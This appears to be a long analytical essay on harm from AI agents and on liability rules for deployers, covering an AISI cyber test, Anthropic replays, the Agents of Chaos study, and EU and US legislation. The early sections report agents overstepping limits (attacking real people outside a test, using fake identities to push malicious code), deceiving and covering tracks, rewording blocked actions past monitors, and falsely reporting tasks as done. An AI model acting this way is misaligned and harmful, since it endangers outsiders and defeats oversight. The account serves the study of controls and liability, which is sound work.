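Long tasks also have their own source of correlated error. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the program that runs it periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. Any mistake in the summary then affects everything that follows. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports such mistakes in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where the summaries used words like "persona" for real people.

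### Harm built from acceptable steps

Suppose the roofing company has another agent run its Facebook page. On Monday the agent posts a photo of a half-finished roof and names the street. On Wednesday somebody asks when the crew will finish, and the agent replies that work starts again on the 14th, when the owners are back from holiday. Neither message reveals much on its own, but anyone who reads both can tell which house is empty and until when.

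A monitor that judges one post at a time would probably pass both. If it also reads the earlier posts, it has to recognise which of them belong together, and 500 actions contain 124,750 possible pairs. A model that reads the whole record doesn't check the pairs one by one, but it still has to connect two ordinary posts among hundreds. Ordinary software can catch harm that depends on a running total, such as three £500 payments that together exceed a daily limit, but nobody has an equally simple way to work out what several disclosures reveal together.

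Auditors have an easier job in this respect, because they judge a year's accounts as a whole before the company releases them. The roofing company's posts go out one at a time, so the monitor's last chance to intervene is the Wednesday reply, and by then Monday's photo is public.

A model can also excuse its steps one at a time. Anthropic paused the record of the Mythos 5 run and asked the model how likely it was that its target was real. The model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it replied that the current step, registering a throwaway account, wasn't the harmful act itself. That was accurate, but the model needed the account to publish the malicious package.

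In another incident, an unreleased Anthropic model broke into a real company's application. Claude Code's automated check would have blocked only 7% of the model's actions. Anthropic thinks this may be because the run looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, in which each step would have been part of the task.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The institute's own July test shows how far an agent can get with steps like these. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test compared an older and a newer cyber range, a simulated network where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI put seven models through the two ranges, for 122 runs in all. It left internet access on, partly so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Nobody told the agents to stay away from the rest of the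 internet or to avoid deceiving people.

In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. It also sent messages and files directly to real people to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. When its contribution was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*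 that AISI had never seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person without prompting.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup. Like Shambaugh, the maintainer acted as a gatekeeper for someone else's agent without having agreed to do so.

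The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. No monitor had been watching the evaluation itself. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

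These conditions were far from ordinary use, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. But AISI (2026) argued in October that the findings matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

### Explanations for the agent's conduct

A faulty prompt partly explains the agent's behavior. In some runs, it led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the intended scope, but in other runs the agent behaved the same way with correct instructions. In August, AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

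To investigate this, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added clues to the agent's summary of its work indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the agent continue in a simulation with no internet access. After about four clues, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. With 16 clues, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25.

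The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The clearly invalid arguments the researchers found were all for the view that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training favoured models that finish their tasks, but describe their evidence for this as fairly indirect.

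Anthropic's own assessment, published the same day, found severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The company had already described something close to motivated reasoning in September, when it examined the earlier break-ins. In the malicious package run, it found that Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet after 1% of its actions. Separate copies of the model, shown the same results one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems.

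One consequence for a deployer is that asking the agent whether a risky step would harm anyone is a weak control. The agent could correctly answer that it would, then take the step anyway. The agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the malicious package flagged about 1% of the actions in that run when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

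### After a refusal

An agent can reword a refused request and resubmit it to the same monitor within seconds. If the monitor catches nine in ten harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent, at least one of seven gets through 52% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a monitor that has rejected one request will tend to reject a close copy. Claude Code's rule of calling a person after three refusals in a row helps because it limits the number of attempts.

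Anthropic tested what its models do when the automated check blocks them. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company but kept gathering information. Anthropic saw Mythos 5 try only simple variations and believes the check would mostly have worked, but Anthropic ran few of these tests.

Instructions also have less effect as an agent keeps working. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 run that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped 90% of the time. When it worked for one more turn after the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and after three turns, 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. The model was already committed to its plan in these trials, so an ordinary agent might respond better. Still, an instruction given once at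 the start of a 500-action task may have little effect by the end, and a program can easily repeat it before every external action.

It is hard to predict when an agent will stop by itself. The unreleased Anthropic model ended its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If it instead kept following the same reasoning, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

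Letting an agent end its task seems to help, at least early on. The unreleased model had started looking for other targets after its original one shut down. In replays, Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it then did so every time within four turns of losing its target. Later in the run, after it had spent a long time considering whether the internet was real, it accepted the same offer only 40% of the time. In the January incident, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working. A deployer whose agent can't reach a supplier should let it report the problem and end the task.

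### The case for relying on better models

A developer might answer that this is mainly a problem with Mythos 5. If newer models overreach less, deployers will have less to block.

Tests that recreate the conditions of the summer's incidents provide some support for this. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Anthropic also gave its models software and data tasks that they couldn't complete without testing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to somebody outside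 the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other coding work (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | |
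| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | | | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 32% |

Models differ enough that choosing a model may matter as much as choosing a monitor. But newer models aren't always better. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's hacking exercise, and each successive OpenAI model did worse in AISI's scenarios. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's count covers more kinds of harm than AISI's, and Anthropic's software tried to draw out bad behaviour, which helps explain why Mythos 5.1 scored 33% in one test and 0.3% in the other.

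A more serious difficulty is that Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5 much more often raise the possibility that they are in an alignment test, which tests how a model behaves rather than how well it can hack. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the roofing company can learn little from its score about what it will do with a real mailbox. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this awareness or better training explains the improvement.

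A model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated could bias the results the other way. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful with people they thought were real. So the tests may understate the danger in one respect and overstate it in another, and nobody has a good way to measure either effect.

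Anthropic has some direct evidence that training helps. Before release, it had two versions of Mythos 5, one trained on early exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. It released the version trained without them. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and its staff found the released version much more usable. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, adding a wider set of such exercises lowered the median score for biased reasoning from 4 to 2, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. These scores also come from simulations, but the experiment compared two versions of the same model, so the model's awareness of being tested is a less obvious explanation for the improvement.

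I think the improvement is probably real to some extent, but it would reduce the need for a deployer's gates only if deployers kept everything else the same. Suppose a better model cuts the harm rate from 0.1% per action to 0.01%, and the company responds by giving it tasks of 5,000 actions instead of 500. The chance of at least one harm per task is still 39%.

### Agents with their own inboxes

In all of those tests, one agent at a time dealt with simulated outsiders. *Agents of Chaos* describes a study of agents that shared channels with real people and each other. The researchers set up six agents on OpenClaw, the same free software that ran Shambaugh's attacker. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, memory that lasted between sessions, and broad control of their own virtual machines. Each had an owner with authority over it,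 but other people and agents could write to it by email or on Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

The study presents eleven cases in which they succeeded. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and accepted an impersonator as an owner. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and in one case agents passed libel among themselves. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. One agent wanted to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting a message, so it disabled its own email program and didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

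Another case was a loop that wasted resources. Two agents that answer each other's emails can easily start such a loop, and a rate limit only slows it down. With its limit of 20 emails an hour, the roofing company's supplier agent could still send 1,240 emails between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday.

Case studies like these show a failure can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures, and one example was enough to establish each. The agents resisted some attempts, including a request to help fake an email's sender. People prompted most of what the agents did, and the agents rarely used the features that would have let them act unprompted, partly because those features were buggy. The study dates from February 2026, so its models are several versions old. It is better evidence about the set-up, in which an agent takes messages from anyone and has to work out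 whose instructions count, than about how a current model would perform.

### One rumour, four deployers

Suppose the roofing company shares a job with Harris Builders, and nobody involved is trying to cause trouble. The roofing company's agent asks a slate merchant to hold an order until Harris has confirmed its half of the payment. The merchant's agent notes "Harris: payment not confirmed" and asks a scaffolding firm's agent whether it has had any trouble with Harris. The scaffolding firm's agent has had none, but it records that the merchant reports payment problems and starts asking Harris for cash in advance. A credit-rating service's agent then collects a report from each firm, counts them as two independent complaints and lowers Harris's rating. Harris loses a contract, even though it has always paid on time.

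A good monitor would not flag any message in this chain. The roofing company's request was accurate, and the merchant's agent only asked a question. The falsehood began when the scaffolding firm's agent turned that question into a report, and the credit service's agent made the error worse by counting the report twice. To detect the error, each agent would have needed to know what the previous company's agent had been told.

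Harris sees only the lower rating. To trace it back, it needs records from four companies. None of them has the others' internal records, and none has much reason to share its own. The names in those records may also be misleading. In the AISI test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so activity under one account could come from several runs. Those agents all had the same deployer, but in *Agents of Chaos*, the agents took orders from strangers and could rewrite their own instruction files. So a log showing that the merchant's agent asked about Harris doesn't prove that anyone at the merchant wanted it to ask.

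Complete records might not settle the matter either. A court would want to know whether Harris would have kept its rating if, say, the scaffolding firm's agent had worded its note more carefully. An engineer could rerun the credit service's agent with a better note, but a model can respond differently to the same text each time. The unreleased Anthropic model stopped in one run but in only 5.5% of the replays. Suppose a better note from the scaffolding firm prevents the lower rating in 40% of reruns, and a clearer question from the merchant prevents it in 60%. Each company could then blame the other or the credit service.

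A crude rule that barred agents from passing on other agents' claims about named businesses would have stopped the rumour at the scaffolding firm. But it would also stop a merchant's honest warning about a customer who pays with forged cheques. A company that adopted the rule would lose those warnings itself, while most of the benefit would go to firms like Harris that may not be its customers.

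## Choosing a liability rule for deployers

Liability can give a company a reason to protect strangers such as Harris Builders from its agent. But every control a deployer can buy sometimes fails, so a liability rule also has to determine who bears the loss when the deployer was careful but harm happened anyway.

Four liability rules would divide the loss differently when an agent causes harm. Under negligence, a deployer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful it was. Capped strict liability is the same, except that it limits how much the deployer pays. A safe harbour protects deployers that had listed controls in place, and the ordinary rule applies to all others.

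### One email under four rules

Suppose the roofing company has bought a blocking monitor since the overnight email and now logs everything the agent does. The staff files are still open because nobody thought about them. The agent confuses the same two men again. This time it writes that the company "had to let him go after an incident with a customer", and the monitor passes the email. The customer mentions it to the man's new employer, who dismisses him, and he loses £40,000 in wages.

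Under negligence, he has to prove that the company was careless. A well-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1947 that it is careless to skip a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Say the open files created a 5% chance each year of a mistake like this. Closing them would have taken an hour's work, worth perhaps £30, and avoided £2,000 of expected harm a year (5% × £40,000). On that test the company was plainly careless, but the man can show this only if he can find out that the files were open.

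The company might reply that nobody could have foreseen this email. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that this defence is weak, because courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. It also argues that so many agents have publicly exceeded their instructions that a deployer ought to know the risk.

The same test may not require the company to bring back its publication step. If the manager earns £25 an hour and spends 17 minutes a night reading emails, 250 nights a year, her time costs about £1,770 a year. If she catches three in four such mistakes, she avoids £1,500 of expected harm. Her reading would catch other mistakes too, but on these numbers alone, a court could find that a careful company would let the emails go out unread.

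Under strict liability, the man has to prove only that the company's agent sent a false statement and that he lost his job because of it. Under a cap of, say, ten times the £1,200 a year that the company pays for its agent, he gets £12,000 and bears the other £28,000 of his loss. Under a safe harbour that requires a monitor and a log, he gets nothing, even though a £30 precaution would have saved his job.

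| Rule | What the deployer pays for | What it encourages | What the victim must prove | Payment for the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Harm that reasonable care would have prevented | Precautions that a court would expect | Carelessness, causation and loss | £40,000, if he can show the files were open |
| Strict liability | All the harm its agent causes | Any precaution worth its cost, and fewer risky tasks | Causation and loss | £40,000 |
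| Capped strict liability | Harm up to the cap | The same, but with less care about harms above the cap | Causation and loss | £12,000 |
| Safe harbour | Nothing, if it had the listed controls | Buying the listed controls and little else | That a listed control was missing, then whatever the ordinary rule requires | Nothing |

With a safe harbour, a small firm knows exactly what to buy, and courts don't have to judge the quality of a monitor. But a list of controls can go out of date quickly. A legislature writing one in 2025 might well have included approval prompts, which stopped few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

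Negligence has a different weakness, which is that it does little to discourage overuse. A deployer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it has no reason to count that harm when deciding how much to use the agent. Suppose the agent saves the company £10 a night but, even with every sensible precaution, does an average of £12 of harm to strangers. The company would run it every night under negligence, but under strict liability it would lose £2 a night by doing so and would go back to writing its own reminders. A court could in theory call the overuse careless, but courts usually judge how someone did something and seldom how often they did it.

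Strict liability can't cover everything an agent writes. English defamation law comes close to it, since a claimant doesn't have to show that the publisher was careless. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court has required proof of at least negligence when a false statement concerns a matter of public interest, so Congress could not simply abolish that requirement for agents.

### Clients that a gatekeeper can't tell apart

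When gatekeepers have to pay for their clients' misconduct, they raise their prices to cover the damages they expect. Hamdani (2003) argues in *Gatekeeper Liability* that these higher prices may drive out law-abiding clients but not wrongdoers.

Suppose a company hosts agents for 1,000 clients, and each client costs it £50 to serve. Ten of the clients are fraudsters, and the host can't tell which. Each fraudster will make £30,000 with the agent and leave the host with £20,000 of damages to pay. To break even, the host has to charge everyone £250, which is £50 for its costs and £200 for expected damages. The 990 honest clients value the agent at only £200 each, so they leave. The price for the remaining ten then rises to £20,050, and they pay it because they still make a profit. If each fraud brought in only £15,000, the fraudsters would leave too and the host would have to close.

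Liability also gives the host a reason to check its clients more closely, and Hamdani weighs this benefit against the damage to the market. If a £20 check on each client finds nine of the ten fraudsters, the break-even price falls to about £90 and the honest clients stay. Strict liability for hosts is much easier to defend where checks are cheap, a condition close to Kraakman's fourth.

The roofing company runs the agent on its own affairs, so it has no such clients and can't drive honest ones away by charging them for the risk that others are fraudsters. Higher expected damages make it use the agent less, or for safer tasks, which are the changes the law is meant to produce.

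Liability is also less likely to make deployers overcautious. An auditor who wrongly refuses an honest client loses a fee, while the client may lose a whole share sale, so an auditor facing heavy liability will refuse too often. But if the roofing company blocks a legitimate reminder, its own £4,000 arrives late. A deployer that bears both the harm from its agent and the losses from wrong blocks has good reason to set its monitor's threshold sensibly. Hosts don't, because much of the loss from a wrong block falls on their users.

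But a small penalty that keeps an auditor careful may not work on a deployer, which gains from everything its agent does. If an agent saves a company £20,000 a year in wages, an expected penalty of £1,000 probably won't change how the company uses it.

### Coffee's cap

John Coffee, an American law professor, proposed making auditors strictly liable up to a cap. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes the plan and argues against parts of it. The cap would be a multiple, perhaps ten, of the highest annual revenue the auditor had recently received from the client. Coffee wanted "to convert the gatekeeper into an insurer", but feared that full liability for a large fraud could bankrupt one of the four remaining big accounting firms.

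Like Coffee, Partnoy prefers strict liability to negligence, because it spares courts an expensive argument over whether the auditor was careful enough. But Partnoy would have the auditor pay a percentage of what its client owes, such as 5%. The law would set a minimum percentage, and the parties could agree on a higher one.

The main objection to a revenue multiple is that it does not vary with the size of the fraud. Partnoy argues that the auditor owes the same multiple whether a scheme does $100 of harm or $100 million, so it will take too much care over small schemes and too little over large ones. The argument about small schemes seems wrong if the multiple is only a ceiling, since the auditor would then owe just $100 for the $100 scheme, but the argument about large schemes is right either way.

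Partnoy also expects auditors to argue over what counts as revenue, and notes that an auditor who charges a risky client more would raise the ceiling on its own liability. On average, though, the two plans may cost about the same. Ten times the average audit fee came to $13 million, and average settlements in recent securities class actions had been roughly $15 million to $25 million.

Revenue is an even poorer measure for deployers. The roofing company earns nothing directly from its agent, which collects money that customers already owed. A cap based on the £1,200 subscription gives the former roofer £12,000, but a company using free software would have a cap of zero. A cap based on the company's whole turnover would probably be too high ever to limit liability for an email.

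A liability ceiling that depended on what the agent can do would match the danger better. An agent that can email strangers could have a higher ceiling than one that only reads invoices, and a company could lower its exposure by removing permissions.

Partnoy's percentage suits hosts better than businesses like the roofing company, because it works only when someone else is liable and the gatekeeper can share that liability. If a host's client uses an agent to defraud people of £100,000, the host might owe £5,000. That would give the host a reason to check its clients, and the price rise that drives away honest clients in Hamdani's account would be much smaller.

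### Logs as evidence

To decide whether the roofing company was careless, a court needs to know what the company told the agent, what it allowed the agent to open, and what the agent then did. The former roofer has no record of any of this, and he doesn't have the email, which went to a customer. The company or its supplier holds the instructions and the log of the agent's steps, the accounting system holds the access settings, and the model provider may hold the text of each request.

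Yao would make the log the main evidence and have courts ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Had a person given the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool requests connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Did the step fall within the permissions the agent had?
4. Was it a high-risk step, such as one that affects a third party, and did the agent take it without asking?

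For the roofing company's email, the answer to all four questions is yes. Chasing the invoice led the agent to the complaint, the complaint led it to the staff files, and the files were open. Under Yao's scheme, the agent therefore used a bad means to pursue the company's own goal. If the invoice work had not led to the email in this way, Yao would treat the agent like an employee pursuing their own business and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

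A company concerned only with lawsuits may prefer not to keep a log. Suppose the former roofer has a 20% chance of proving his £40,000 claim without a log and a 70% chance with one. Keeping the log raises the company's expected bill from £8,000 to £28,000. Yao argues that missing or selective logs should count against whoever controlled the logging. A court could assume that the missing record would have hurt that party, or make that party prove it took care. If this raised the roofer's chance of winning without a log to 80%, the company's expected bill would be £4,000 higher without a log than with one.

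It is less clear who controls the logging in a small business. The roofing company's supplier decides what the software records and for how long, so the supplier should often bear the penalty for a missing log. An agent may also interfere with its own records, as OpenAI's agents tried to do. Even then, it seems right to hold the deployer responsible, because this gives the deployer a reason to store the log where the agent can't reach it.

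Logs also put privacy at risk. A full record of what the roofing company's agent did would include customers' complaints and the contents of staff files, and the longer that record is kept, the more time there is for someone to steal it.

Strict liability requires fewer records, though the victim still has to show who deployed the agent. Strict liability also gives the deployer a reason to want the log, because it needs to show the developer that the model caused the mistake. The deployer has little reason to hide the log from the former roofer, since it has to pay him whether or not it was careless.

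### European rules

The EU's AI Act gives deployers duties, but most of the Act's obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and report serious incidents. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but some claims can be brought later than that. In Ireland, for example, people normally have a year to sue for defamation, so a deployer could lawfully delete the log before it was sued.

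These duties don't apply yet because, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the rules wouldn't cover an agent that chases invoices. They could cover the same agent if an Irish roofing company asked it to rank job applicants, because recruitment is another of the listed areas. Classifying systems by intended use is awkward when one agent can do either job on request. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that the Act is based on the assumption that systems have stable risks and clear divisions of responsibility.

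The EU's new Product Liability Directive is aimed mainly at developers. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. A deployer becomes liable in the manufacturer's place only if it substantially modifies the product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

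The victim still has to show a defect, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. Blycha and colleagues note that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release. And if a manufacturer fails to produce evidence that the court has ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. This presumption is similar to Yao's rule on missing logs.

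The directive would do little for most victims of the agents described so far. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and lost data, but not damage to reputation. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped PocketOS when an agent deleted its database.

### American bills

Most of the recent US proposals target developers. The clearest example is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the Act as draft legislation, so in October it was not yet a bill before Congress.

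Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have gone further, introducing a bill that would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Stanciuc mentions only developers, who would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds like a negligence standard. If Graham's broader account is right, the bill would also partly close the gap in hacking law that arises when no person intended the break-in. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. That may hurt the bill's chances.

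The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, treats deployers as secondary defendants. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary describes the deployer's liability as limited to substantial modification and intentional misuse. Leaving the staff files open is neither, so the roofing company would probably not be liable.

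By contrast, a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft comes closest of these American proposals to an ordinary negligence rule for deployers.

Two other bills address problems that liability alone can't solve. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one, from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, would have NIST, the US standards agency, write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, so someone like MJ Rathbun's deployer could ignore them. The other, from Senator Mark Warner, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies that vet agent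 vendors. A small business that can't assess a monitor itself could then at least choose a vetted supplier.

| Measure | Status | Target | Would it cover the roofing company's email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers | No, since chasing invoices isn't a high-risk use |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 | Mainly developers | No, since the harm is to reputation and wages |
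| Hawley-Murphy bill | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Operators and developers in Graham's account | No, since nobody hacked anything |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Developers | Perhaps, but only against the developer |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Developers first, then deployers that modify or misuse a system | Perhaps, but mainly against the developer |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Developers and deployers | Perhaps, if the company should have foreseen the harm |

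Courts may set standards before Congress does. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of making misleading statements about safety. A ruling on which safeguards and monitoring are adequate would guide other companies that run agents, though few of them test agents' hacking skills.

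### Incident reports

On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Stanciuc quotes its warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The demand covered Anthropic, which was both developer and deployer in that case, but a roofing company that deployed an agent would hardly count as an AI company.

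The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would make a similar duty part of federal law. It would require large frontier developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Companies that failed to comply would face civil penalties. The draft, too, would leave out ordinary deployers.

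Reports could improve later controls, though they can't stop the act they describe. A host that doesn't know how often agents cause harm can't tell whether its monitor should block a flagged action. Reports from many companies would give it a minimum figure for how often this happens. They would also help victims, because a deployer could hardly call a mistake unforeseeable after twenty other companies had reported it.

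The effect of a reporting deadline depends heavily on whether it runs from the incident or from its discovery. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days after it found the tip, but more than eleven weeks after its model sent it. If the deadline ran from discovery, a company could avoid having to report by never looking for incidents. If it ran from the incident, a company that searched its old records thoroughly might find only incidents that it was already too late to report.

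Auditors' reluctance to look for fraud is a similar problem, and Cunningham suggests rewarding effective gatekeepers as well as threatening poor ones. A regulator could similarly reduce penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports itself. Otherwise a company that searches its old records, as Anthropic did, may end up worse off than one that never looks.

### Deployers who can't pay

Strict liability does little for a victim if the deployer can't pay. Suppose a deployer with £15,000 in savings runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing £200,000 of damage. The expected harm is £2,000 a year, but he expects to pay only £150, because he can't lose more than he has. A £500 precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by £1,000 a year but his own expected loss by only £75, so he won't buy it.

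Compulsory insurance could change this. An insurer that has to cover the full £200,000 would charge at least £2,000 a year, or £1,000 with the precaution, so the owner would save £500 by buying the precaution. But the insurer must be able to check that the precaution is in place. Yao suggests setting premiums according to an agent's logs and safeguards, with surcharges for agents that have few limits.

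If insurers can't check how careful deployers are, they face the same difficulty as Hamdani's gatekeepers. They have to charge careful and careless deployers the same premium, and where insurance is voluntary, the careful ones are likely to go without.

Insurance may also be hard to find. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording, available from January 2026, that excludes claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. A company could discover after the harmful email that its ordinary business policy doesn't apply. But Yao cites an AI liability policy for small businesses that HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, announced in March 2026. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would deter people from using agents at all if they had no way to insure against it.

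A bond avoids some of these problems, because the deployer puts up the money before anything goes wrong. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) combines a bond with a safe harbour. People affected by an agent would periodically decide whether it may keep running, by spending units of a special currency for or against it. Approval would release a limited budget of computing power, and the agent's hardware would enforce the limit. The safe harbour would cap the liability of a deployer that kept within the authorised limits.

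The voting formula favours broad support over a few large contributions. It adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who spend 4 units each therefore count for (5 × √4)² = 100, while one objector who spends 36 counts for 36. The supporters spent only 20 units in total, but they win if their lead exceeds a set margin.

This might suit an agent that manages a shared budget for a housing co-operative, whose members know each other and can see what it does. It wouldn't suit the roofing company, because the former roofer wouldn't know the agent existed until it had harmed him, and a computing budget limits how much an agent writes but not whether what it writes is true. Chandra and colleagues themselves exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, and they say the main open problem is the risk that an agent might manipulate its own voters.

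The bond could be useful without the voting. If a host required every client to deposit £10,000 before the client's agent could contact strangers, a victim could claim against the deposit even if nobody could find the client. Many honest individuals can't afford £10,000, though. A smaller deposit for an agent with fewer permissions would exclude fewer of them, but it would also leave less for victims.

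### Developers or deployers

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that developers should bear more liability because only they control a model's design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. Yet developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses, which have little ability to test or fix the model. In a companion proposal, the institute calls for making developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm, arguing that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

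The argument is strong for mistakes that many deployers share. Suppose a model confuses people with the same surname, and the developer could fix this for £1 million. Spread over 100,000 deployers, the fix costs £10 each, far less than the £1,770 a year the roofing company would spend to have its manager read every email. In a remark quoted by Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also argued for making "the creators" liable for what they build, although he prefers existing law to new rules.

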